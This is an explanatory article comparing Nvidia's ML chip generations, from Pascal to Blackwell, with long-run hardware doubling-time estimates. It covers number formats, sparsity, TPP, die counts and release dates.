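# Machine-learning chip generations and the long-run hardware trend: did the latest jump exceed it?

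## What is a chip generation, and how is its performance compared?

Machine-learning accelerators are chips that do the arithmetic of neural networks quickly. Companies use them to train models, which means adjusting the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit the data, and for inference, which means using the finished model to answer requests. Nvidia makes the most widely used ones and calls them GPUs (graphics processing units), because they descend from chips that drew images for video games. Google designs its own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Amazon its Trainium chips, AMD its Instinct line and Huawei its Ascend line. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, lists more than 180 accelerators in its hardware database.

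A chip generation is a new design that a maker sells as the successor to its previous one. Nvidia names its generations after scientists. Pascal arrived in 2016, followed by Volta, Ampere, Hopper, Blackwell and, in 2026, Rubin. Makers advertise each generation as a large jump, but computing hardware has improved exponentially for decades, so buyers should expect some jump every couple of years. A launch claim therefore means little until one compares the chip's gain with the gain that the trend implies. Makers also have a lot of freedom in how they present the chip's gain.

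### What the chips do, and why they rarely reach full speed

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication. The network stores what it has learned as large tables of numbers, called weights, and computes each output by multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the products. The basic step, called a multiply-accumulate, multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Chipmakers count this as two floating-point operations and measure speed in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. One TFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP/s.

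With Volta in 2017, Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that do many multiply-accumulates at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first version multiplied two 4×4 matrices and added a third in one tick of the chip's clock. The product has 16 entries and each needs four multiply-accumulates, which makes 64 per tick. Each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so a hypothetical chip with 500 such cores and a clock of 1.5 billion ticks a second would reach 500 × 64 × 2 × 1.5 billion operations a second, or 96 TFLOP/s. Datasheet figures are theoretical ceilings of this kind, which Nvidia calculates at the chip's boosted clock speed.

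Real programs often run well below a chip's peak speed, and memory is a large part of the reason. The weights sit in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor, and the tensor cores can't use them until they arrive. Suppose a chip performs 1,000 trillion operations a second and reads 4 trillion bytes a second from memory. To stay fully busy, it must do 250 operations for every byte it reads. A chatbot writing one word for one user needs only two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each one-byte weight, so the arithmetic runs at under 1% of its peak. Serving 125 users together would raise this to 250 operations per byte, because the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them.

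But each user's conversation also takes up memory, and once the memory is full, the operator cannot add more users. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), a paper on running AI agents, argues that this capacity limit can leave both the arithmetic units and the memory bandwidth underused at the same time, which the standard models of chip speed miss. It identifies the links between chips as the next bottleneck. A large model does not fit on one chip, so it is split across several, which have to exchange partial results and wait for one another.

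Arithmetic speed has long grown faster than memory speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that, among each year's top Nvidia chips, 16-bit operations per unit of memory bandwidth rose about 30% a year from 2007 to 2025. *InferenceX Articles*, from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that bandwidth grows two- to threefold per generation, but that latency, the delay before requested data arrives, does not improve.

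Peak FLOP/s can overstate what a new chip delivers, or understate it if the maker improved memory and links between chips more than arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page listing the organisation's research, reports that capacity for agentic inference (running models that act over many steps) grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit peak compute grew 2.6 times. The first figure is based on an index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic.

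### Number formats and sparsity

A number format sets how many bits a chip uses for each number and how it splits them between range and precision. FP16, a 16-bit format, stores a model weight of 2.3 as about 2.301. BF16 also has 16 bits but uses more of them for range, so it stores the weight as about 2.297. The usual FP8 format for weights stores it as 2.25. With four bits, FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives, so it rounds 2.3 to 2.

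Neural networks tolerate a lot of this rounding, and shorter numbers need smaller multiplier circuits and less memory traffic. As a rough rule, halving the bits per number doubles a chip's operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Common formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink them further.

This lets a chipmaker draw a steeper chart by quoting newer chips at lower precision. *NVIDIA Blackwell architecture for AI factory* (Wright, 2024) includes an Nvidia chart, presented with the promise of a thousandfold gain in eight years, that lists Ampere at 620 TFLOP/s in FP16, Hopper at 4,000 in FP8 and Blackwell at 20,000 in FP4. Those figures rise 32-fold in two generations. Converting Blackwell's figure to FP16 by the doubling rule gives about 5,000, an 8-fold gain over Ampere. The remaining factor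 of four comes from cutting the numbers from 16 bits to 4. *GTC Wrap-Up*, part of Nvidia's launch material, shows the same effect in a single generation, with Blackwell at 2.5 times its predecessor's performance per chip in FP8 and 5 times with FP4.

Some call the pace of Nvidia's progress "Huang's law", after its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that it yields a growth estimate nearly double their own because it mixes number formats, from FP16 down to FP4.

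I̶t would be wrong to call the format gain fake.

A company that can run its model in FP4 without losing quality gets more output from Blackwell, which has FP4 circuits that Hopper lacks. But each halving of the bit width provides this gain only once, and a buyer whose work needs 16 bits gets none of it. Comparing chips in the same number format is therefore a better way to judge whether they are improving faster than they used to.

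Datasheets often include another doubling, for sparsity. Since Ampere, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip zeros when at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero, and the company then quotes twice the speed. Most models do not fit that pattern unless developers prune them to it. The doubling raises the quoted speed of Nvidia's H100, the main Hopper chip, from 989 to 1,979 TFLOP/s, and SemiAnalysis lists the practice among the rules of what it calls "Jensen math". Ampere's 620 on the chart also includes sparsity, which Volta's tensor cores did not support, so the increase from Volta to Ampere includes a factor of two that most users never saw. Comparing dense throughput, the figure without the doubling, avoids this problem.

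### Total Processing Performance and the H100-equivalent

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), which administers export controls, wanted a measure that a change of format would not upset. Its Total Processing Performance (TPP) multiplies speed by the length of the numbers:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions, and the formula multiplies it by 2 because the industry usually counts each one as two operations. The rule uses only dense values, and if a chip supports several formats, the highest TPP counts. In the bureau's example, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800, so halving the bit length while doubling the speed leaves TPP unchanged.

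A chip's TPP is the same across number formats only if its speed doubles each time the bit width halves. Nvidia's B300, a 2025 refresh of Blackwell, is 3.1 times as fast in FP4 as in FP8. Del Sozzo and colleagues list it at 4,500 TFLOP/s in FP8 and 14,000 in FP4, which gives a TPP of 36,000 in FP8 and 56,000 in FP4. TPP also leaves out memory, links, price and power, so two chips with the same TPP can differ widely in what they deliver.

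A related unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), expresses computing capacity as a number of H100 chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit operations by the H100's, which makes Google's TPUv7 worth about 2.3 H100e. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and 8 bits because AI companies now widely use such formats in both training and inference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, defines one H100e as 989 TFLOP/s in FP16 or a TPP of 15,824. The two definitions give similar values for most chips, but the B300 comes to about 2.3 H100e by the 8-bit count and 3.5 by its highest TPP.

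### Dies, packages and racks

A die is one piece of silicon. A package holds one or more dies and their memory, and a rack links many packages into one system. "Per GPU" was clear enough when a package held a single die, as most of Nvidia's did before Blackwell. But lithography machines can only print a die up to a certain size, and Nvidia's dies had nearly reached that limit. With Blackwell, Nvidia put two dies in each package, joined by a 10-terabyte-per-second link that lets them operate as a single GPU, as The Decoder reported at the launch.

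A year later Nvidia changed how it counts GPUs. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU, Vera CPU* reports Huang's explanation that, from Rubin onwards, "GPU" would mean a die rather than a package. The Blackwell rack was called the NVL72 after its 72 packages, but the first Rubin rack, also with 72 packages, became the NVL144. SiliconANGLE (2025) compared the 72 GPUs of the first with the 144 of the second, which looks like a doubling even though the number of packages is the same. Huang's later sales figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs also counts dies, and *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) works out that it means 3 million packages. The NVL144 name did not last, and SemiAnalysis now calls the rack the Vera Rubin NVL72.

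The size of a generation's gain can depend on whether performance is counted per die or per package. If each new die is 1.25 times as fast as the old one and the package holds two dies instead of one, the gain is 1.25 times per die and 2.5 times per package. The per-die gain is closer to how much the silicon improved, while the package is what a buyer installs. Del Sozzo and colleagues treat a multi-die package as one GPU when they fit their trends, so the per-package gain should be compared with those trends. The export rules' "performance density", which is TPP divided by die area, is a useful cross-check. It stays the same if TPP doubles only because the package holds twice as much silicon.

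### Dates, and the test against the trend

The time between two generations also depends on which date is used for each: announcement, first shipment, widespread sales or use. Nvidia announced Blackwell on 18 March 2024 (King, 2024). A design flaw then lowered the yield, the share of working chips from each batch, and TechRadar's *100% Nvidia's fault* (2024) put the start of shipping in the latter part of the year. You and colleagues report that Blackwell made up about a third of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2025 and most of its AI chip sales by the middle of that year. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, notes that Microsoft had a Blackwell rack running in October 2024, but more than a year passed before OpenAI released a model trained on such racks.

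Rubin's name was public even further ahead, in June 2024 (King and Savov, 2024, *Nvidia says next-gen AI platform Rubin to come in 2026*). Google, by contrast, tends to announce a TPU around the time production ramps up, so the two companies' announcement dates mark different stages of a chip's development. It is safest to compare two chips using the same kind of date for both. First-shipment dates suit questions about the pace of engineering, and volume-shipment dates suit questions about how much computing power exists.

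With a gain and an interval in hand, the test is short. The trend-expected gain is the improvement that the long-run trend implies for the time between two chips:

trend-expected gain = 2^(years elapsed ÷ doubling time)

The doubling time is the number of years the measured quantity takes to double. Dividing the observed gain by the gain expected from the trend gives a ratio, and a ratio above 1 means the observed gain exceeded the trend.

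If two chips ship two years apart and the doubling time is 2.3 years, the expected gain is 2^(2 ÷ 2.3), or about 1.8 times. Suppose the old package has one die and reaches 1,000 dense TFLOP/s in FP8, while the new one has two dies and reaches 2,500. The new chip also reaches 5,000 dense TFLOP/s in FP4, or 10,000 with sparsity.

| Comparison | Observed gain | Ratio to trend |
|---|---|---|
| New sparse FP4 against old dense FP8 | 10 | 5.5 |
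| New dense FP4 against old dense FP8 | 5 | 2.7 |
| Dense FP8, per package | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Dense FP8, per die | 1.25 | 0.7 |

Depending on the comparison used, the same chip beats the trend more than fivefold or falls short of it by a third. TPP gives a 2.5-fold gain, which agrees with the third row. At a doubling time of 2.3 years, a gain of that size would normally take about three years, but it took two.

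The dates affect the result less than the formats do. Six more months between the chips would raise the expected gain from 1.8 to 2.1 and cut the third ratio from 1.4 to 1.2. The doubling time matters more, and it must describe the same quantity as the gain. Del Sozzo and colleagues find a doubling time of 1.43 years for 16-bit speed across Nvidia's data-centre chips. At that rate, the expected gain over two years is 2.6, so the 2.5-fold jump falls just short of the trend.

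## How fast has computing hardware improved over the long run?

The hypothetical chip in the last example beat a trend in which speed doubles every 2.3 years, but fell just short of one in which it doubles every 1.43 years. Over ten years, hardware becomes about 20 times as fast on the first trend and about 127 times as fast on the second.

Researchers estimate a doubling time by plotting chips' performance against their release dates and fitting a curve of steady exponential growth. Del Sozzo and colleagues, who work at the research group MIT FutureTech, use

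performance = α × e^(βt)

where t is the date in years and the fit determines α and β. Yearly growth is then e^β − 1, and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ β. For 16-bit speed, their β is about 0.48, which gives growth of 62% a year and a doubling time of 1.43 years. Nobody disputes this arithmetic. Published estimates differ because researchers chose different chips and different measures of performance.

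### Moore's law and Huang's law

Moore's law, as usually cited, is that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. Transistors are the microscopic switches that make up a chip's circuits. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, suggested a doubling every year in 1965 and revised it to every two years in 1975. The Chip Letter, a newsletter about chips and their history, points out that Moore was not predicting speed. It describes the law as an economic cycle in which better chips find bigger markets and the revenue pays for better factories.

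For several decades, speed rose along with transistor counts. Smaller transistors could switch faster without using more power per unit of area, a relationship known as Dennard scaling. This relationship broke down around 2006. Transistor counts kept growing, but the speed of an ordinary processor on a single task grew more slowly. Designers have since increased speed mainly by adding circuits that work in parallel, which suits matrix multiplication very well but many other programs badly. People who compare GPUs with "Moore's law" usually mean a doubling of speed every two years, which is a convenient yardstick but not one that Moore proposed.

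Huang's law is about performance, though what it claims has changed over time. At Nvidia's 2018 developer conference, Huang said that the company's GPUs had sped up molecular dynamics simulations 25-fold in five years, compared with tenfold under Moore's law, and spoke of "a new law". Tekla Perry of *IEEE Spectrum* named it after him. A 25-fold gain in five years is a doubling every 1.1 years. The tenfold figure assumes a doubling every 18 months, which is a harder comparison than a doubling every two years, since that would give only a 5.7-fold gain over the same period.

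In 2020, Christopher Mims of the *Wall Street Journal* redefined the law as AI chips more than doubling in performance every two years, which is barely faster than Moore's pace. But in the same article, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, put the gain for one class of AI calculations at 317-fold between November 2012 and May 2020, or a doubling about every 11 months. By 2024 Nvidia was presenting the thousandfold gain in eight years described in the previous section, which Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate as 138% a year, or a doubling every 0.8 years.

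They object that the 2024 version rests on only five GPUs or architectures and skips many years. They also call it "certainly incorrect" to project a trend that depends on ever shorter number formats, since bit widths cannot keep falling. Both objections hold, but format mixing explains only part of the law's speed. Nvidia's figures rise from 19 TFLOP/s in FP16 for the P100 to 20,000 in FP4 with sparsity for Blackwell. Removing the sparsity doubling and converting to 16 bits leaves about 2,500 TFLOP/s, which is still a 130-fold gain in eight years, or a doubling every 1.1 years. Much of the rest comes from the starting point. The P100 was Nvidia's last flagship without tensor cores, so the eight years include the whole jump to tensor cores and none of the slower growth before it.

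Some critics doubted that Huang's law existed. Joel Hruska of *ExtremeTech* argued in 2020 that it could not exist independently of Moore's law, that eight years of data were too few, and that chipmakers were taking the easiest gains first. The Chip Letter replies that the gains have now lasted eleven years, and that Nvidia attributes only a factor of about 2.5 in a thousandfold gain to manufacturing. It accepts the third point and proposes a weaker law: machine-learning hardware improves faster than Moore's law, but at a declining rate. That version is easier to defend, but it doesn't specify a rate to compare a new chip with.

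### Early estimates of performance per dollar

Forecasters' estimates of how long computing performance per dollar takes to double have varied. In 2001, the economist William Nordhaus found a doubling time of 1.6 years, measuring performance in instructions per second. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found 1.7 years with the same measure, but 2.3 years with floating-point operations.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published an important early estimate for GPUs, *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS*. It tracked tensor-core speed separately, because tensor cores perform only fused multiply-adds, a form of the multiply-accumulate step. According to Epoch AI, which later tabulated the results, performance per dollar doubled every 4.4 years in FP32 (17% growth a year), every 3.0 years in FP16 (26%) and every 1.8 years for FP16 fused multiply-adds (47%).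 Epoch AI put little weight on the fastest figure, which followed the best value available at each date and rested on nine data points. Still, the estimate already showed the disagreement found in later studies, with slower progress on a general-purpose FP32 measure than on one closer to what neural networks need.

In 2022, Epoch AI published a study with a much larger sample. It combined two existing datasets to cover 470 GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, released between 2006 and 2021. The researchers dropped older models, mostly because data sheets from before 2006 rarely gave a theoretical speed. FP32 performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. For the 91 GPUs with FP16 figures, FP16 performance per dollar doubled every 2.30 years, which is not significantly different.

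Performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years among the 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train well-known machine-learning models, and every 2.95 years among the GPUs that offered the best value in each month. Epoch AI preferred a baseline of about 2.5 years for AI over the 2.07-year figure. The interval around 2.07 ran from 1.54 to 3.13 years, so the difference between 2.07 and 2.5 could be chance. Laboratories might also have moved up to better GPUs over time, in which case those 26 GPUs would show faster improvement than the hardware as a whole.

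The study's main weakness was its choice of FP32. By 2022 most serious training used tensor cores and shorter number formats. Marius Hobbhahn, who worked on the study, later wrote that FP32 was the wrong measure for modern machine learning and that the team had known this at the time. Hobbhahn had concluded from the study that computing power grew more slowly than people thought, but now thinks its effective growth is probably faster than Moore's law. Economists have had the same problem. Martin Baily and colleagues found that GPU speed grew only 23% a year, which Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute to leaving out tensor cores and mixing laptop and desktop GPUs with data-centre ones.

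### Steady growth plus a step

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) used a main sample of 47 accelerators, including Google's TPUs, that researchers had commonly used in notable machine-learning experiments between 2010 and 2023. FP32 speed in this sample doubled every 2.3 years, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 2.6. Another 1,948 GPUs of all kinds improved at nearly the same rate from a lower level. Price-performance, adjusted for inflation, doubled every 2.1 years, with a wider range of 1.6 to 2.9. Operations per watt doubled every 3.0 years, and memory capacity and bandwidth doubled about every four years.

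Google does not sell its TPUs, so the researchers estimated their prices from cloud rental rates, assuming that the provider kept a 40% profit margin. They also warned that measuring performance in FP32 is biased against specialised chips, which devote most of their silicon to other number formats.

The study did not fit trends for tensor-core speeds because it had only seven to ten chips for each of the main formats. Instead, it measured how much faster each chip ran in the newer formats than in FP32. The average speedup was about eightfold for tensor-core FP16 and 13-fold for 8-bit integers, while the H100's speedups were 15-fold and 30-fold. At a doubling time of 2.3 years, an eightfold gain equals about seven years of ordinary progress. On this account, computing hardware had kept improving at its usual rate, and machine learning also got a large one-time speedup from the new formats.

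Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, repeated the exercise with 16-bit speeds and found growth of 36% a year. This figure is meant to exclude the gain from tensor cores. In a companion analysis, Epoch AI fitted a separate line for each format and estimated that tensor-core FP16 was about 11 times as fast as ordinary FP32 on average. The new circuits and formats account for about half of the overall improvement since they appeared.

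The 36% figure is uncertain. In 2025, The Chip Letter quoted an Epoch AI estimate of 32% a year, or a doubling every 2.5 years, for the same measure. Epoch AI's chip-by-chip data also probably includes some tensor-core speeds in the ordinary FP16 series, which would raise that series' growth rate. The data lists the H100 at 130 TFLOP/s in ordinary FP16 and 990 on tensor cores, but it lists the B200, one of the main Blackwell chips, at 2,200 in both series.

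### Why the MIT estimate is so much faster

Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. Across all of them, FP16 speed grew 62% a year. They also fitted a trend to each year's top chip, chosen by average peak speed at 16, 32 and 64 bits. That series grew 69% a year, doubling every 1.32 years.

The MIT series covers only Nvidia's data-centre chips, so it leaves out many slower or rarer devices in Epoch AI's data. The two sources also treat tensor cores differently, which matters more. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's P100 of 2016 at about 21 TFLOP/s in FP16. The V100 of 2017 reached 31 on its ordinary cores and about 120 on its tensor cores. Epoch AI puts these two V100 speeds on separate trend lines, whereas the MIT series goes straight from 21 to 120, a nearly sixfold gain in little more than a year. Nvidia's chips from before 2016 had no FP16 circuits,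 so the MIT series uses their FP32 speeds and therefore also includes the gain from halving the number of bits.

Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the switch from ordinary FP32 to tensor-core FP16 adds to the trend. Growth of 36% a year from 2007 to 2025 multiplies speed by about 250. The switch adds an elevenfold increase, bringing the total to about 2,800, or 55% a year over 18 years. A step near the middle of the period raises the slope of a fitted line even more than it raises this start-to-end rate, so the switch probably explains most of the gap between 36% and 62%.

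Del Sozzo and colleagues have good reason to count the two kinds of core together, because the cores compete for the same space on the chip. Nvidia gave the B300 very few 64-bit circuits, for instance, and could use the room for tensor cores. Tracking each kind of circuit separately misses the gain from such a trade. They also object that Epoch AI's sample of about 170 devices gives too much weight to chips that few people use. Epoch AI partly concedes this, warning in its analysis of number formats that the results will be less accurate if flagship chips follow a different trend from the rest.

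The joined series is the better record of what Nvidia's customers could buy. A laboratory that replaced its P100s with V100s could get several times the speed. But the series' growth rate is a poor guide to the next chip, because Nvidia cannot introduce tensor cores a second time. The group's objection to Huang's law also applies, more weakly, to its own series, which includes one cut from 32 bits to 16. The researchers answer that early chips handled 16-bit numbers with their 32-bit circuits, and that their analysis does not assume further cuts. The cut still steepens the fitted line. Without that factor of two, growth of 62% a year over 18 years would be about 56% a year.

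Starting the comparison after the switch to tensor cores removes that step from the trend. In Epoch AI's data, tensor-core FP16 speed rose from about 120 TFLOP/s for the V100 in June 2017 to 2,200 for the B200, which Nvidia announced in March 2024, and 2,500 for the B300 in August 2025. Speed therefore doubled every 1.6 years up to the B200, or every 1.9 years up to the B300. These estimates are crude because they use so few chips, and part of the gain comes from Blackwell's second die. They suggest that even without the switch to tensor cores, the speed of Nvidia's flagships has doubled in less than 2.3 years, but more than 1.43 years.

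The MIT rate also applies only to the types of arithmetic that Nvidia chose to favour. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the speed of 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need, grew 40% a year on chips with many 64-bit circuits and 20% a year on the others. Memory bandwidth grew 23% a year. They say Epoch AI missed the comparison of arithmetic with memory. That is a little unfair, because Epoch AI's 2023 study reported that memory was falling behind, though it did not track the ratio chip by chip.

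The estimates differ less when they account for price. Launch prices rose 15% a year across Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and 23% for the top chip of each year. FP16 speed per dollar therefore grew only 41% a year, close to the 39% implied by Epoch AI's 2023 study. The gap with Epoch AI's later data is 11 percentage points for speed per dollar, compared with 26 for speed alone. The MIT figure does not adjust prices for inflation, and doing so would raise the growth rate by a few points. It also leaves out about a third of the chips, because Nvidia seldom publishes prices for its largest GPUs and big customers negotiate their own.

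### Is the long-run trend itself accelerating?

All these estimates assume a constant growth rate, which some people think is a mistake. They point to a chart by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, which plots calculations per second per dollar from the mechanical calculators of 1900 onwards. The points curve upwards even on a logarithmic scale, so the doubling time has been getting shorter. In 2023 a defender of the argument added a $270 AMD gaming card that performs about 21 trillion FP32 operations a second, and found it close to the curve.

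According to that curve, the doubling time was 0.93 years in 2023 and still falling. Computing would become about ten times cheaper by 2030 at a constant exponential rate, but roughly a thousand times cheaper on the accelerating curve. The proposed explanation is that each technology, such as the vacuum tube or the integrated circuit, improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, before another replaces it. If so, a study of GPUs alone would overestimate the future doubling time, because it would miss the jump to the next technology.

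Critics replied that there was no theoretical reason to expect an exponent inside an exponent, and that a curve fitted by eye could give almost any answer when extended. They also pointed to physics. Transistors cannot be smaller than atoms, and erasing one bit of information takes a minimum energy of

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The energy limit is real but distant. A B300 at its rated 1,100 watts spends about 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules on each FP16 operation, some 150 million times the minimum for one bit. Even if each operation erases thousands of bits, a lot of room remains, so this limit alone does not rule out a thousandfold gain by 2030.

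The defender answered the physical objections by saying that the chart measures price-performance, and that prices can fall even if chips stop getting faster. Nvidia's launch prices have instead risen, although buyers also get a much larger product for the money.

The historical record is a more serious problem for the argument. Intel's desktop processors improved slightly faster in the late 1990s than Nvidia's top GPUs have since 2007, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, which does not look like steady acceleration. The curve has also fit the data poorly since 2023. It implies that performance per dollar should at least double every year, but Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar AI chip buyers got grew about 49% a year, even counting gains from shorter number formats. A few years of data cannot settle a claim about a century, and a new technology could still bring a jump. But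 for now, the accelerating curve is a poor guide to how much one chip generation should improve on the last.

### Which baseline suits which question

The table shows the gain that each main estimate predicts between two chips released two years apart. It also includes another energy figure, from Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, which looks at the leading GPUs and TPUs and finds a faster rate than the 2023 study did with FP32.

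| Baseline | What it measures | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Expected gain over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | Transistors per chip | 41% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Huang's law, 2018 | Speed of a scientific simulation | 90% | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Huang's law, 2024 | Peak speed, with mixed formats and sparsity | 138% | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| AI Impacts, 2019 | FP32 speed per dollar | 17% | 4.4 | 1.4 |
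| Epoch AI, 2022, all GPUs | FP32 speed per dollar | 33% | 2.46 | 1.8 |
| Epoch AI, 2022, machine-learning GPUs | FP32 speed per dollar | 40% | 2.07 | 2.0 |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | FP32 speed | 35% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | FP32 speed per dollar | 39% | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | FP32 speed per watt | 26% | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | Memory bandwidth | 19% | 4 | 1.4 |
| Rahman | 16-bit speed | 36% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
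| Rahman | Speed per watt, leading chips | 40% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, all chips | FP16 speed | 62% | 1.43 | 2.6 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, top chips | FP16 speed | 69% | 1.32 | 2.8 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, all chips | FP16 speed per dollar, not adjusted for inflation | 41% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, top chips | FP16 speed per watt | 55% | 1.57 | 2.4 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, all chips | Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 | 1.5 |

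The best baseline for judging whether AI hardware as a whole has departed from its long-run trend is a doubling of same-format speed every 2.3 years, because that figure covers many makers and mostly leaves out the one-time gain from tensor cores. A doubling every 1.32 years is the right baseline for judging whether a new Nvidia flagship exceeds Nvidia's own trend, because it compares the top chip with earlier top chips. A chip can miss this more demanding standard without any slowdown in the underlying engineering. Between flagships two years apart, a gain from about 1.8-fold to 2.8-fold exceeds the first baseline but falls short of the second.

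A buyer with a fixed budget can expect performance per dollar to double every 2.0 to 2.5 years. For a data centre that cannot get more electricity, the estimate that speed per watt doubles every two years is more useful than the older three-year estimate, which ignores tensor cores. When memory bandwidth limits speed, as it often does when a chatbot serves few users at once, a gain of only 1.5-fold in two years is normal. Moore's law is suitable for judging progress in transistor counts, and Huang's law for checking whether Nvidia's chips are improving as fast as the company advertises.

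## How large were Nvidia's jumps from Pascal to Blackwell, and what produced them?

This section uses the specifications of six flagship chips, from the P100 to the B300, to compare Nvidia's jumps with both the general doubling time of 2.3 years and the 1.32-year doubling time that the MIT group found for the company's top chips.

| Chip (generation) | First shipments | Dense 16-bit TFLOP/s | Shortest format on its fastest circuits | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (watts) | Transistors (billions) | Dies per package |
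|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (Pascal) | Q2 2016 | 21.2 | FP16 | 0.73 | 300 | 15.3 | 1 |
| V100 (Volta) | Q3 2017 | 125 | FP16 | 0.90 | 300 | 21.1 | 1 |
| A100 (Ampere) | Q2 2020 | 312 | INT4 | 1.56 | 400 | 54.2 | 1 |
| H100 (Hopper) | Q4 2022 | 989 | FP8 | 3.35 | 700 | 80 | 1 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | Q4 2024 | 2,250 | FP4 | 8.0 | 1,000 | 208 | 2 |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | Q3 2025 | 2,250 | FP4 | 8.0 | 1,100 | 208 | 2 |

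The dates are rounded to the nearest quarter, and some are estimates. The A100's date is firm because Nvidia said on launch day, in May 2020, that the chip was already in full production and shipping. The transistor counts come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast*, which tabulates Nvidia's data-centre chips back to 2013.

Number formats did not get shorter with every generation. The A100 could multiply 4-bit integers (INT4) at 1,248 trillion operations a second, according to Nvidia's *A100 Datasheet*, but Nvidia's H100 sheet lists no format shorter than 8 bits. Blackwell brought back 4-bit arithmetic in a floating-point format, which represents small values more accurately than integers do.

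The B200 and B300 figures are for the modules in Nvidia's eight-GPU servers. The versions in its 72-package racks draw more power and run slightly faster. Lockwood lists the B300 at 2,250 dense TFLOP/s in a server and 2,500 in a rack. This difference explains why Epoch AI's data seems to show a small 16-bit gain from the B200 (2,200) to the B300 (2,500), although there was no gain between comparable versions.

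### The gains against the two trends

| Step | Years | Observed gain | Expected gain, 2.3-year doubling | Ratio | Expected gain, 1.32-year doubling | Ratio | Gain in memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to V100 | 1.25 | 5.9 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| V100 to A100 | 2.75 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| A100 to H100 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| H100 to B200 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
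| B200 to B300 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Each new architecture beat the 2.3-year trend, though Ampere barely did. Only Volta beat the MIT trend, by a factor of three. From the V100 to the B200, speed rose 18-fold, twice the gain expected from doubling every 2.3 years but only 40% of the gain expected at the MIT rate.

Nearly all of Volta's gain above the trend came from tensor cores. Without them, the V100 was 1.5 times as fast as the P100 in FP16, which is almost exactly what the slower trend predicts for 15 months.

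The A100's 2.5-fold gain came from more ordinary engineering. A GPU's tensor cores sit in blocks called streaming multiprocessors, and the A100 has 108 of these, up from 80 in the V100. Each block also does twice as much per clock cycle, 1,024 multiply-accumulates instead of 512 (Nvidia, 2020), but the clock runs about 8% slower. Together these changes give 1.35 × 2 × 0.92, or about 2.5. Nvidia advertised gains of up to 20-fold for the same chip, but that figure compares sparse tensor-core arithmetic in a shortened 32-bit format with full FP32 on the V100's ordinary cores.

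Programs that made little use of tensor cores gained less. Slides from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF, 2021) show the A100 running nine scientific programs 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast as the V100, close to the 1.7-fold gain in memory bandwidth.

### From the A100 to the H100

The H100 made the largest jump since Volta. Its dense 16-bit speed is 989.4 TFLOP/s, against 312 for the A100:

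observed gain = 989.4 ÷ 312 = 3.17

The A100 shipped in the second quarter of 2020 and the H100 in the fourth quarter of 2022, two and a half years later. The two baselines give

2^(2.5 ÷ 2.3) = 2.12 and 2^(2.5 ÷ 1.32) = 3.72

and the ratios are 3.17 ÷ 2.12 = 1.49 and 3.17 ÷ 3.72 = 0.85. The H100 therefore beat the general trend by half and missed Nvidia's own trend by 15%.

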